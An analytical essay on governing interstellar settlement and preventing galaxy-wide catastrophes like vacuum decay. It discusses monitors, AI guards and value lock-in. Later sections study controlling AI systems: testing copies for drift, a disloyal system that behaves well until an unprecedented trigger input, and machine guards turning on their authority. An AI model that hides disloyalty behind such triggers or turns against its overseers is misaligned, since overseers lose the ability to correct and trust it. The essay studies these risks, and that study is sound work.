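If settlers lived in virtual worlds, the machines outside would have the power. The inhabitants could study the physics of their own world without learning how to destabilise the real vacuum. JordanStone sees few practical difficulties if digital minds can be conscious, though the philosopher David Pearce argues that they cannot. But if the machines at different stars could change their own goals, they would themselves be powerful, divergent and abundant. They would also have to ignore any inhabitant who tried to persuade them to act on the outside world.

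Low-technology settlements are safe only while their technology stays limited. Humanity went from the first farms to nuclear weapons in roughly ten thousand years, and these settlements might have to last for millions of years. Guardians would have to watch for forbidden inventions and protect the inhabitants from asteroids and self-replicating probes, and they would need the technology that the settlements had given up.

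Staying at home would avoid these risks but waste almost everything the universe has to offer, so JordanStone does not consider it a serious option. A wiser civilisation might still choose not to settle other stars, much as people came to value Antarctica for wildlife and research after expecting to mine it and fight over it. But a single dissenting group with a ship could start settlement again. Staying at home also would not reduce the number of alien civilisations, and JordanStone argues that if there were any, a small and cautious humanity might have no influence over how they behaved.

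### Six requirements for a galactic government

JordanStone's essay of 2025 took a more ambitious approach. It argued that a government able to prevent galaxy-wide catastrophes would have to:

1. spread ahead of settlers, or at least with them;
2. be impossible to overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid;
3. know every possible route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe or to astronomical suffering;
4. be able to observe any activity connected with those routes;
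5. have the power to stop anyone from following them;
6. find emerging alien civilisations and either work with them or become part of them.

JordanStone writes that the third, fourth and fifth requirements "basically describe God", and admits that the system sounds authoritarian. The essay suggests that humanity may need to build a superintelligence before it settles other stars. It also considers a back door that would allow a galaxy-wide catastrophe if the government failed to prevent astronomical suffering. The back door would give anyone who wanted to destroy the galaxy an obvious target.

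Taken literally, the requirements demand near-total knowledge and power. No government could be sure that it knew every route to catastrophe. In 1954, American scientists understood the basic physics of hydrogen bombs, but they expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

A cautious government could, however, ban every experiment that creates conditions not already common in nature, without knowing which of them were dangerous. This ban would prohibit much harmless science and would not protect against dangerous ideas.

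The government would also need less power than JordanStone's comparison suggests. It would need enough to defeat the strongest settlement or alliance within reach, not unlimited power. An imperfect government would still be worth having, since stopping nine attempts in ten would reduce the risk.

How much a government would have to observe depends on what it was trying to prevent. If it were concerned only with enormous machines, it could ignore almost everything people did. But astronomical suffering might take place inside computers that looked ordinary from the outside, so to rule it out, the government would have to inspect the computations themselves, including private ones. Much of the system's intrusiveness therefore comes from trying to prevent astronomical suffering as well as galaxy-wide catastrophes. A government that tried only to prevent the catastrophes might be able to leave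 people much more privacy.

### Whether narrow monitoring would be enough

*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* quotes Jacob Watts's proposal to put a monitor in every settlement. The monitor would look only for signs of something like an attempt to trigger vacuum decay, and would instantly delete everything else it recorded. It would have little power beyond alerting others. JordanStone finds this practical and thinks it could expose a dangerous project long before construction began.

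The machines that physicists have suggested for triggering vacuum decay would be conspicuous. According to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018), a collider that reached the Planck energy would be about ten million kilometres across, 26 times the distance to the Moon, even with the strongest electromagnetic fields that empty space can sustain. Lacki adds that ordinary atoms could not withstand such fields, so a machine made of normal matter would have to be several thousand times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A monitor could spot either machine without reading private messages.

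The monitor would also have to watch magnetars, which are extremely magnetic dead stars, because Lacki notes that magnetic fields like theirs might make a smaller accelerator possible. It would have to look for attempts to make black holes too, and recognise all these projects while they were under construction. A short burst of neutrinos from a Planck-energy collider might be detectable across the whole galaxy, but if the collider had triggered vacuum decay, the bubble would arrive almost immediately after the neutrinos.

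Narrow monitoring works less well against other threats. Settlers would probably use self-replicating machines to build their own industries, so a monitor could tell a weapon from a construction tool only by inspecting its programming. To catch a dangerous idea, it would have to read messages. Each added power makes the monitor more like the all-seeing government it was supposed to replace.

But the monitor doesn't have to deal with every threat. Settlements could defend themselves against self-replicating probes, for instance with the debris fields that JordanStone suggests placing around star systems to destroy anything approaching at close to the speed of light. Prevention matters most for vacuum decay, because there is no defence against it, and the known proposals for causing it are also among the easiest to detect. Narrow monitors combined with local defences are therefore a serious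 alternative to the six requirements. This approach would fail if somebody found a way to trigger decay with small equipment, or if a settlement tampered with its monitor. Settlers would have thousands of years to try, and the contest in which programmers hid malicious code in weapons-inspection software suggests that tampering can be hard to detect.

### A forbidden experiment two hundred light-years away

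An alert is useful only if someone can act on it in time. Suppose a settlement 200 light-years from home begins building a machine to trigger vacuum decay in year 0 and finishes it in year 100. Light from the start of construction reaches home in year 200, when the machine has been running for a century. If the government immediately launches a fleet at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the fleet meets the bubble of vacuum decay in year 253, 47 light-years from home, and the bubble reaches home in year 300.

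In general, a force D light-years away that travels at a fraction v of the speed of light needs

D × (1 + 1/v) years

to arrive, counting from the first visible sign of the project. From two hundred light-years away at 90 per cent of the speed of light, this is 422 years. From a base five light-years away it is under eleven years, which might be soon enough if the machine took decades to build. But if the settlement could hide its work until the last year, the force would have to start from less than half a light-year away. No neighbouring star is that close.

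Even a force that arrived in time would have to defeat a settlement that had been expecting it. A guard already inside the system could damage the machine while it was half built, which would take far less force than an invasion. The guard would need standing permission to act, because asking the home government and getting an answer would take four hundred years. JordanStone mentions proposals for faster-than-light communication, such as using quantum entanglement, but considers them most likely incorrect.

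This is why the first of JordanStone's six requirements is so important. If settlers arrive alone and build up their defences, any guard sent later may have to fight its way in. When JordanStone wrote the essay, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first interstellar mission would launch in 2248. JordanStone thinks an early launch might not be fatal, because the first ships would be slow. Later ships could overtake them and invite the settlers to join a common system. But the settlers might refuse and be strong enough to resist being forced to join.

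### Ord's constitution, and when a rule needs a ruler

Ord's common constitution would restrict settlements much less than JordanStone's galactic government would. It would ban hostile acts, advanced weapons and improper seizures of territory, but settlements could otherwise choose their own laws, religions and ways of life.

On paper, this constitution is much narrower than a singleton, but it would have similar effects if it worked. A ban on improper seizures requires somebody to decide who may take which star, and the allocation of territory is one of Bostrom's examples of what a singleton controls. A successful ban on advanced weapons would keep every settlement too weak to challenge whoever enforced it, so the enforcer would be a singleton even if it never interfered in anything else.

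The constitution could avoid creating a singleton only if no higher authority enforced it on the settlements. As with Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, the settlements might all obey it because any that broke it would lose the others' help and trade. The constitution would contain only a few prohibitions, which would not coordinate the whole society closely enough to make it a singleton.

Whether such a rule would be enough depends on how many settlements it takes to cause a catastrophe. If triggering vacuum decay required the pooled resources of thousands of stars, the conspirators would need centuries to organise, and the other settlements would have time to notice and object. An agreement might then be enough, without a ruler. If one settlement could trigger it alone, an agreement would fail the first time a settlement ignored it, and each system would need a guard that its inhabitants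 could not overpower.

The resource cap with an enforcer explicitly relies on a ruler. Outposts, virtual worlds and low-technology settlements could work without a galaxy-wide ruler, but only if those who ran or guarded them could be trusted not to cause a catastrophe themselves. A ban on expansion needs an authority at home that can stop every ship from leaving. Putting the same AI at every star requires no ruler as long as the copies stay alike, but a central authority that could rewrite them would become a ruler.

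Monitors backed by local guards are the hardest case to classify. A guard that could only disable giant accelerators would enforce one rule without otherwise governing the settlements. But its list of banned machines would be fixed at launch, so it could not respond to dangers discovered later. Anyone able to add to the list could eventually ban anything. The settlements might share this power by voting on each change, but if they were spread across the whole galaxy, sending out a proposal from the centre and collecting the votes would take about 100,000 years.

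## Whether an authority could keep its values and its control

Guards in every star system would reduce the risk of a galaxy-wide catastrophe only while they kept doing their job. To have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years without significant change, an authority would need a combined risk of overthrow and corruption averaging about one in a million per century. No government in history has come close to that, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial intelligence could make it possible.

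### Stability, lock-in and value drift

A feature of society is stable if it will very probably persist. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature as becoming locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, but only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability afterwards. In global value lock-in, powerful actors might at first end up with many different values, but later they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside that set.

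Lasting a long time is therefore different from being locked in. An empire might survive for a million years by luck, even though a coup could have ended it in any year. Conversely, a bubble of vacuum decay would lock in the destruction of distant settlements long before it reached them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives a political example, in which either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence arrives. Which country dominated might narrow the range of long-run outcomes, even if its system of government later changed dramatically.

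Lock-in could also happen without a single authority. Forethought points out that if star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, and the future would be permanently multipolar. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if society has some fixed chance each century of entering a permanent state, it will eventually enter one. If that chance were 0.1 per cent, it would almost certainly do so within a million years. But that state could be a tyranny, a balance of power or extinction.

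Value drift is gradual, unintended change in the goals of an actor or its successors. An authority whose purpose is to obey its voters has not drifted if it changes a law because they voted to change it. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection.

### The argument that lasting control is feasible

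The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It has four premises:

1. People could store detailed values for millions of years without losing information.
2. They could build AI systems that pursue those values.
3. If some of these systems drifted, others could detect and reverse the change.
4. An institution that already dominated the world could use such systems to suppress every rival.

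If all four are true, a dominant institution could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it, and they accept that almost nobody may want to create an institution they could not later change.

They consider the arguments about storage and rivals solid, but are less sure about building loyal systems and preventing drift, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of change. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and is willing to give up economic growth and new technology. An authority over space could not rely on stagnation from the start, because it would first have to develop interstellar travel.

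### Storing values for a billion years

Written rules are a poor way to store values because nobody can ask the writers about cases they didn't foresee. With AGI, people could store a mind instead and question it about each new case. It could be an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent years learning what the founders meant. A human brain holds perhaps hundreds of terabytes of information, according to estimates quoted in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, so a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) might be enough for one mind.

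Stored data slowly picks up random errors, which can be corrected by keeping several copies of each bit and regularly resetting them all to the majority value. A comment in the EA Forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* calculates how many copies this would take, assuming that each bit has a 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> chance of flipping per day, a rate for ordinary computer memory. A billion years is about 3.65 × 10<sup>11</sup> days, so a bit stored only once has a 0.4 per cent chance of never flipping over that time.

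With three copies and a daily reset, the bit is lost only if two copies flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>−22</sup>. Over a billion years, each bit has about a one-in-four-billion chance of being wrong. But a petabyte contains 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, so about two million of them would still be wrong. With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day to corrupt a bit, and the whole petabyte would have a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving the billion years intact.

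An earthquake could destroy all five copies if they were in the same building. The comment's design therefore uses five separate sites, with five copies at each. Each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on any day and is replaced within a day if it fails. The chance that at least one site is always working for a billion years is 99.96 per cent. This requires 25 petabytes of storage for each petabyte of data. Another commenter worried that so much duplication would put a civilisation at a competitive disadvantage, but it would need this protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

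This method needs a functioning civilisation to replace worn-out hardware, and it corrects only errors that occur independently. If the founders stored the wrong values, or a saboteur changed every copy at once, the majority vote would preserve the error.

### Building systems that pursue the stored values

The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of it, though they do not claim that anyone has solved it. The institution would need only human-level systems. It could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could ban rival systems that were faster but less safe. And its systems' values would not have to match the founders' exactly. For example, a system that enforced a ban on weapons of mass destruction would have to stop flagrant violations,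 but it could decide some borderline cases differently from its designers. This leeway helps a narrow authority, such as an enforcer of Ord's constitution, more than one with a general mandate to make the future good.

The argument still depends on people solving alignment before AI systems become powerful enough to take control, and nobody has done so yet. In 2025, Forethought believed that machines could enforce a permanent treaty between rival powers only with future advances in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. Better behaviour from today's systems would be weak evidence of how a machine would behave after ten thousand years at a distant star.

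If people fail to solve alignment, independent human powers might not survive. Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems with unintended goals would more likely end up ruling the world. Their rule might last as long as the authority people had meant to build.

### Detecting and reversing drift

A mind can be stored unchanged, but it has to learn when it is in use, and learning could change its values. If an AI system's goals were separate from the rest of its thinking, protecting the file that contained them would be enough to preserve them. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so experience can alter them. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that AI systems will have a separate module for values. He adds that potential immortality does not make values stable, since firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change greatly.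 Even an unaltered goal can become unclear. For example, an order to protect every person would be hard to interpret if settlers began to copy and merge their minds.

Finnveden and colleagues propose safeguards meant to work even if goals cannot be separated from learning. When a difficult case arose, the institution could start an unaltered copy of the original system, explain the case and ask for a judgment. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. The explanation might bias the copy, so the institution could start many copies, give them the facts in different orders and have them discuss the answer.

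Some work takes long experience, which makes constant resetting impractical. An AI engineer might spend years on a design while less experienced copies checked each step for danger. Testers could also put the engineer through simulated emergencies or examine its internal workings. They would look for three signs of drift:

- its wishes plainly contradict the original values;
- a less-informed copy, given a fair summary of its reasoning, is confident that it has broken a rule that the original never wanted broken;
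- its conclusions depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

If the institution could not settle a disagreement between copies, it could choose a safe but imperfect option and avoid the troublesome argument in future. At the extreme, it could stop all inquiry that might change its values, including philosophy, or even halt technological progress.

Testing could still miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it receives an input the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The system could easily verify the factors by multiplying them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems whenever such an unprecedented input appears. Testers would also need a lot of computing power to simulate centuries of isolation at another star in full.

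Flaws that every copy shares are a more serious problem. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a commenter imagined a civilisation whose fixed goal was to produce happiness. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. But the argument is convincing only because of a weakness in the way all the systems reason, and the design produces something else. Asking more copies would not help, because the argument would convince them too.

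Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be wrong 0.9 per cent of the time. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that the case triggers a flaw they all share, a majority of even a thousand copies will be wrong about 1 per cent of the time.

A reply suggested having many different people and AI systems review such arguments under different conditions. It also mentioned banning a civilisation's systems from doing anything that resembled philosophy, but called this a bad idea. The commenter doubted that a ban could leave technology unaffected, since using a new technology safely often involves philosophical questions. An authority that had to anticipate new routes to galaxy-wide catastrophe would find it especially hard to stop learning. The commenter also objected that knowing a civilisation could preserve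 its values means little without knowing what it would have to give up. If the only method sacrificed 99 per cent of what the universe could offer, few people would want to use it.

### Holding power against rivals

Finnveden and colleagues attribute the fall of past governments to invasion, the deaths of leaders, rebellion, and new technology that favoured different values. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" was defeated in war after 12 years, and Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and loyal machines could replace the soldiers and officials whose support a coup requires. Immortal leaders might make less difference than expected, since an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

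A dominant institution could even assign an AI system to watch every person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so this could become affordable. Finnveden and colleagues think that much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building powerful weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are most doubtful about cybersecurity, because a single hack might disable a highly centralised system everywhere.

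The institution would not need perfect control from the start. Forethought describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period. It would have about a 17 per cent chance of lasting 17 periods, or 1.3 million years. If the risk instead halved with each period, it would have an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

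Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* suggests a reason the risk might rise instead. Large software systems accumulate so many connections between their parts that each change becomes harder, until people throw them away and start again. Legal systems become tangled similarly, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Replacing an AI official with a fresh copy would not simplify the laws and machinery it administered. The authority could rewrite those too, as the emperor Justinian simplified Roman law, but if it did so badly, there would be no rival system to replace it.

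Hanson's comparison is stronger as a warning about incompetence than about loss of power. Declining firms and empires often lose to competitors, but a dominant institution would have none, so it could become slow and wasteful without losing control. That would still be dangerous if its job was to recognise a new kind of weapon before somebody used it.

### Drift across interstellar distances

On Earth, local systems could refer difficult cases to one central interpreter. Finnveden and colleagues prefer this arrangement for complex values because supervisors would only have to check that each system intended to do what the interpreter wanted. If different regions interpreted the values separately, small differences might build up and lead to conflict. But distant guards could not wait centuries for an answer, so they would have to decide urgent cases themselves.

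Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in could survive even when expeditions are separated. If every expedition had stable values, each could stay faithful to the original values without consulting the others. When two expeditions met, they could settle their differences by a procedure agreed before they left. This would work even if they had developed different methods, unless one had changed so much that it no longer accepted the procedure.

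Suppose each of ten thousand guards has a one-in-a-million chance per century of drifting permanently from its values. Over a million years, about a hundred of them would drift. If they all obeyed an equally reliable central interpreter, there would be only a 1 per cent chance of any drift, but it would affect every guard. Separate guards are therefore better at preserving most of a civilisation but worse at preventing galaxy-wide catastrophes, since one corrupted guard might be enough to cause or permit one. This is the problem a single authority was supposed to solve, although separate guards would still improve safety if they drifted less often than independent powers chose to cause a catastrophe.

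Several copies of the guard in each star system could vote on every decision, but they would have lived through the same events and heard the same arguments, so their values might all drift together. Copies at other stars would have had different experiences and could act as a check, but only after years of delay. If defenders have a strong advantage, those copies might also be unable to remove a guard whose values had drifted.

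An authority could shorten the communication delays it experiences by living where time passes more slowly. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss, 2025) considers people living close to the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, where gravity would make time pass up to ten thousand times more slowly for them. A journey of 100,000 light-years at nearly the speed of light would take only about ten years by their clocks. But distant settlements would then have up to ten thousand years to plan a rebellion for each year that passed for the government. The government could avoid this only if the settlers lived in slowed time too, and any who refused would gain an enormous advantage.

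Scattered guards could act as a single authority without exchanging messages if they would all make the same decisions, or would follow the same procedure when they disagreed. If they would ignore the procedure or fight, they are separate powers with a common origin. The home government could not tell which was currently true, because its latest reports from distant guards would be thousands of years old.

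Between galaxies, even old reports eventually stop. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* calculates how many one-way messages a colony and its home galaxy can exchange in turn before cosmic expansion separates them. For a colony at distance d whose founders travelled at a fraction v of the speed of light, the number is

R/d − 1/v,

where R is 16.6 billion light-years, the greatest distance that light leaving today could ever cover. A colony in NGC 300, a galaxy six million light-years away, could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way. One in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange about 70. If a civilisation expanded at half the speed of light, only an eighth of its final volume could ever send a question home and receive an answer.

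The paper also points out that a civilisation whose goals concerned only its home galaxy would have no reason to settle regions that could never send anything back. Expansion would be more likely to continue if each settled galaxy had its own reasons to settle the next, because those reasons could change without stopping the expansion. A civilisation could therefore keep expanding long after its original values had disappeared.

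### Settlers who leave first

An authority could limit its own drift by occupying only a few neighbouring star systems, close enough for messages to travel between them in a few years. But it would have to stop everyone else from leaving, since anyone who left could build a rival civilisation beyond its reach. Finnveden and colleagues think that unauthorised departures would probably stop being a danger once the authority had sent out its own settlers and controlled all accessible resources in space.

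If some settlers left before the authority existed, its ships might be able to overtake them. Suppose the settlers travel at speed u, and the authority sends faster ships at speed w after a delay of T years. If both speeds are fractions of the speed of light, the faster ships catch up at a distance of

uwT/(w − u) light-years.

If the settlers travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light and the authority's ships leave 200 years later at 50 per cent, the ships catch up after about two light-years, less than halfway to Proxima Centauri. If the settlers travel at 40 per cent, the ships catch up only after about 400 light-years. The settlers could stop at a nearby star long before that and have almost 200 years to build defences before the ships arrive.

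Early settlers are therefore a serious problem only if they leave in fast ships. Forethought estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach. Once anyone could launch such craft, a lead of even a few years might be permanent, because a ship travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could never catch one that had left earlier at the same speed.

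### Aliens and the end of usable energy

An authority that dominated humanity might still meet aliens stronger than itself. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he rejects the idea that any power on Earth could fix its values for ever. Finnveden and colleagues also estimate that we would first see another civilisation billions of years from now, even assuming aliens are fairly common. Aliens are therefore a reason to doubt that an authority could keep its values and its control for trillions of years, but they hardly affect whether it could do so for the next few million.

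The absence of visible neighbours supports this. Wright and colleagues calculate that a spacefaring species could spread through its galaxy in less than a billion years, a small part of the Milky Way's age. Since no species seems to have done this in the Milky Way, the nearest rivals are probably in other galaxies. If the authority eventually met a rival and defence was easier than attack, each might keep its own values inside its own borders. If conquest was possible, Finnveden and colleagues think the outcome would be hard to predict.

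In about 150 billion years, cosmic expansion will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled all the galaxies still within its reach would never face an outside rival again. It could then continue until it ran out of usable energy, as the second law of thermodynamics predicts it eventually would. An authority that never left Earth would have much less time, because the ageing Sun will end complex life there in one to two billion years.

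## Risks that gather in the authority itself

An authority that could keep its values for millions of years could keep bad values for just as long. The future could then be lost even if everyone survived. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls this an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation remains intact but stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value.

### Who would want the dystopia

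Ord classifies unrecoverable dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, but competition may push everyone into one. In an enforced dystopia, a few people impose their wishes on the rest, as the Party does in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they live in because they share a mistake about what is good. They might all follow a false religion, or fail to notice that some beings around them are suffering.

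A single authority would make undesired dystopias less likely, since it could stop the competition that leads to most of them. It would make enforced dystopias more likely, because nobody can impose a way of life on ten thousand star systems without power over all of them. It would also make desired dystopias more likely, because a mistake by the authority could be enough to cause one. Without an authority, every settlement would have to make the same mistake, since a single dissenting one could keep an alternative alive.

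An authority could also create an undesired dystopia. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes a dictator who orders an AI system to keep pursuing the regime's goals after the dictator's death. Once the dictator's supporters had died too, the AI system would still enforce the regime, even though there might be nobody living under it who wanted it.

Not every tyranny is an existential catastrophe. An older version of the 80,000 Hours page quotes Ord's test, which is whether the regime destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future. If those chances outlast the regime, it was only a "dark age". A thousand years of tyranny would be horrifying, but would take up only 0.1 per cent of a million-year future.

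### Mistakes that the founders sincerely believe

Suppose the founders of an authority believe that digital minds cannot feel anything, so they write a constitution that protects only biological people. A thousand years later, most of the minds in ten thousand star systems are digital. They own nothing and work until somebody deletes them. If they can suffer, this is a catastrophe, even though nobody in the government is cruel. Guards faithful to the constitution would stop any settlement that tried to free the digital minds by force. The opposite mistake could be just as bad. Founders who wrongly believed that machines could be happy might replace every living person with machines that felt nothing.

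Good intentions do little to prevent this kind of mistake. If Europe's rulers had written a permanent constitution for the galaxy in 1750, it would very probably have allowed slavery.

The best reply is that founders could make a procedure permanent but leave the values open to change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, for example, that machines could ensure a civilisation always made its decisions democratically.

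But a procedure can contain the same mistake, because somebody has to decide who may vote. If every digital copy of a person has a vote, a faction can win an election by copying its members, but if no digital mind has a vote, the election rules repeat the founders' original error.

Finnveden and colleagues mention another possible remedy. Institutions that took philosophy seriously might come to behave similarly whatever values they started with, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. An authority might then find its own mistakes. But an authority that banned philosophy, the most extreme protection against value drift, would also preserve its founders' errors.

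### Why tyrannies have ended so far

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a world government could make tyranny last much longer. His chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) starts from twentieth-century governments that tried to control every part of life, including those of Russia, Germany and China. They killed over 100 million civilians, but Caplan thinks they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. They used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants. Most people did not want to change, so the regimes threatened them and carried out the threats on a massive scale. The regimes imprisoned or murdered people who could not change, such as those born into the aristocracy.

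If a future regime could alter people's wishes directly, it could turn an enforced dystopia into a desired one. It would no longer need terror, and most of its subjects might sincerely support it.

The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. In extracts from the chapter published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky. Hitler's regime fell in a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan thinks the later leaders softened partly because they knew people in freer countries were living better.

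A totalitarian state could try to prevent this by shielding its future leaders from foreign influence, but it would then risk falling dangerously behind its rivals because its leaders would know too little about them. A totalitarian world government would avoid this problem, because no foreign army could defeat it and no freer country could show its leaders or subjects a better way to live. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and any technology that solves the problem of succession the main technological danger.

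He estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate depends heavily on the number of independent countries:

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap, and parents are free to use it as they choose | 3% |
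| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Political views are partly heritable, as Caplan explains in another extract on Econlib, so a regime could use genetic screening to exclude people likely to oppose it.

Caplan's estimate of the risk of lasting totalitarianism is 250 times higher with one country than with many, but this ratio exaggerates the danger of founding a world government peacefully. A totalitarian state that conquered the world would also leave only one country, so the 25 per cent includes tyrannies that created a world government as well as world governments that became tyrannies. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of ending up with one country, and a quarter of that, or 5 percentage points, is totalitarian. If conquest accounts for 4 of those 5 points, the remaining 16 of the 20 points are world governments that began in some other way,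 and only 1 of those 16 is totalitarian. The chance that such a government becomes a lasting tyranny is then about 6 per cent.

For the next century, 80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody will then attempt it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent. If the risk stayed the same for ten centuries, it would add up to about 3 per cent, close to Caplan's 5 per cent.

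The agreement means little, because nobody has tested forecasts over such long periods. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), a major study of expert political judgment found that forecasts of more distant events were less accurate. The study also collected a few forecasts for a hundred years ahead, but nobody can check them until 2097. Caplan admits that his figures involve guesswork, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

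History doesn't clearly support his explanation either. A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that the most ruthless person wins power and then removes everyone nearly as ruthless, so the next leader is bound to be milder. If so, tyrannies would soften without any foreign example. The reader adds that North Korea may be an exception because its rulers can choose equally brutal heirs from within the family. An AI successor could be an even clearer exception, since a dictator could test it before handing over power.

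*Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments*, a post on LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from an informal look at history. Its author thinks dictatorships are not very stable and that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent change of power, but concedes that there are no good examples of large, modern democracies cut off from the rest of the world. Tokugawa Japan and isolated villages are the nearest comparisons for some purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* notes that a world government has arguably never existed, so any evidence about how one would fail is indirect.

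Caplan's argument applies only partly to space. Independent star systems could still set an example, because news can travel between stars by radio. But if defence is much easier than attack, they could only limit the spread of a neighbouring tyranny, not overthrow it, and it might last as long as a single authority would.

### Capture from within

An authority could also begin well and fall into worse hands. A faction might take it over by controlling appointments, as Joseph Stalin did. When he became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, the post seemed mainly administrative, but he used it to fill the party with people who depended on him. In *Inside Job*, Zupan treats this as a general problem of officials pursuing their own agendas and undermining popular control from inside the government.

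A successor might not need a faction. If the guards in every star system obey whoever holds a certain office, the next person to hold it can use them for any purpose.

The authority's guards are another danger. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered the Roman emperor it was supposed to protect and auctioned the throne. Machine guards might also turn on the authority they protect if their goals changed. They would also remove a check on human rulers. 80,000 Hours notes that military leaders have sometimes refused orders they thought unjust.

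Anyone who captured an authority over space would gain more than they could by capturing any government in history. For example, whoever captured JordanStone's galactic government would have a complete list of the ways to cause a galaxy-wide catastrophe.

The best defence would be to build machines that obey a constitution instead of an officeholder. Anyone trying to seize the authority would then have to deceive or rewrite the machines. But people would still have to interpret the constitution when a new kind of case arose, and to repair and update the machines, so those people would become the new targets.

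Two readers of Caplan's extracts disagreed about whether written limits would help. One thought that a planned world federation would be harder for a would-be despot to take over than a country, because there would be no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. The other replied that governments already ignore written limits on their power, and would ignore them more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

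An authority over space would have little of the federation's advantage, because its whole purpose would be to prevent an emergency. A despot could always warn that some settlement was close to destroying the galaxy, and most people could not check the claim. According to the older 80,000 Hours page, Caplan sees fascism and communism as movements that believed the world faced a grave danger that only great sacrifices could avert. He worries that "overblown doomsday worries" will become the excuse for a world government that turns totalitarian.

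### Errors that no outsider could notice

From 1948 until the mid-1960s, the Soviet government banned the teaching of mainstream genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Geneticists in other countries continued their work, so Soviet scientists could eventually learn from it. Bostrom expects rival states to limit each other's failures in this way, among others. If a single authority had banned genetics everywhere, nobody would have been doing the research that showed Lysenko was wrong.

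A similar mistake about physics could destroy everything. Suppose an authority forbids settlements to build giant particle colliders but builds one for its own research. Its physicists mistakenly calculate that the collider cannot trigger vacuum decay. Independent physicists might have found the error, but for ten thousand years they have had no equipment to test the theory. The authority then causes the catastrophe it was founded to prevent. It could make this mistake even if it were better informed than anyone else, as the American scientists who underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb probably were.

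The authority could make the opposite mistake and ban something harmless. It might decide that a useful way of collecting energy was dangerous and leave most of the output of ten thousand stars unused. This mistake could last even longer, because it would never cause an accident and the ban would prevent the experiments that could show the method was safe.

An authority could try to replace foreign critics by funding several rival research institutes and rewarding them for finding errors. This would help catch ordinary mistakes. But the institutes might all train their scientists in the same theories, and the authority could close any institute whose findings it disliked.

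### One flaw in every system

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers that the software was meant to protect. An authority that used the same guards in ten thousand star systems could suffer a similar common-cause failure, because all of those systems would share any flaw in the guards.

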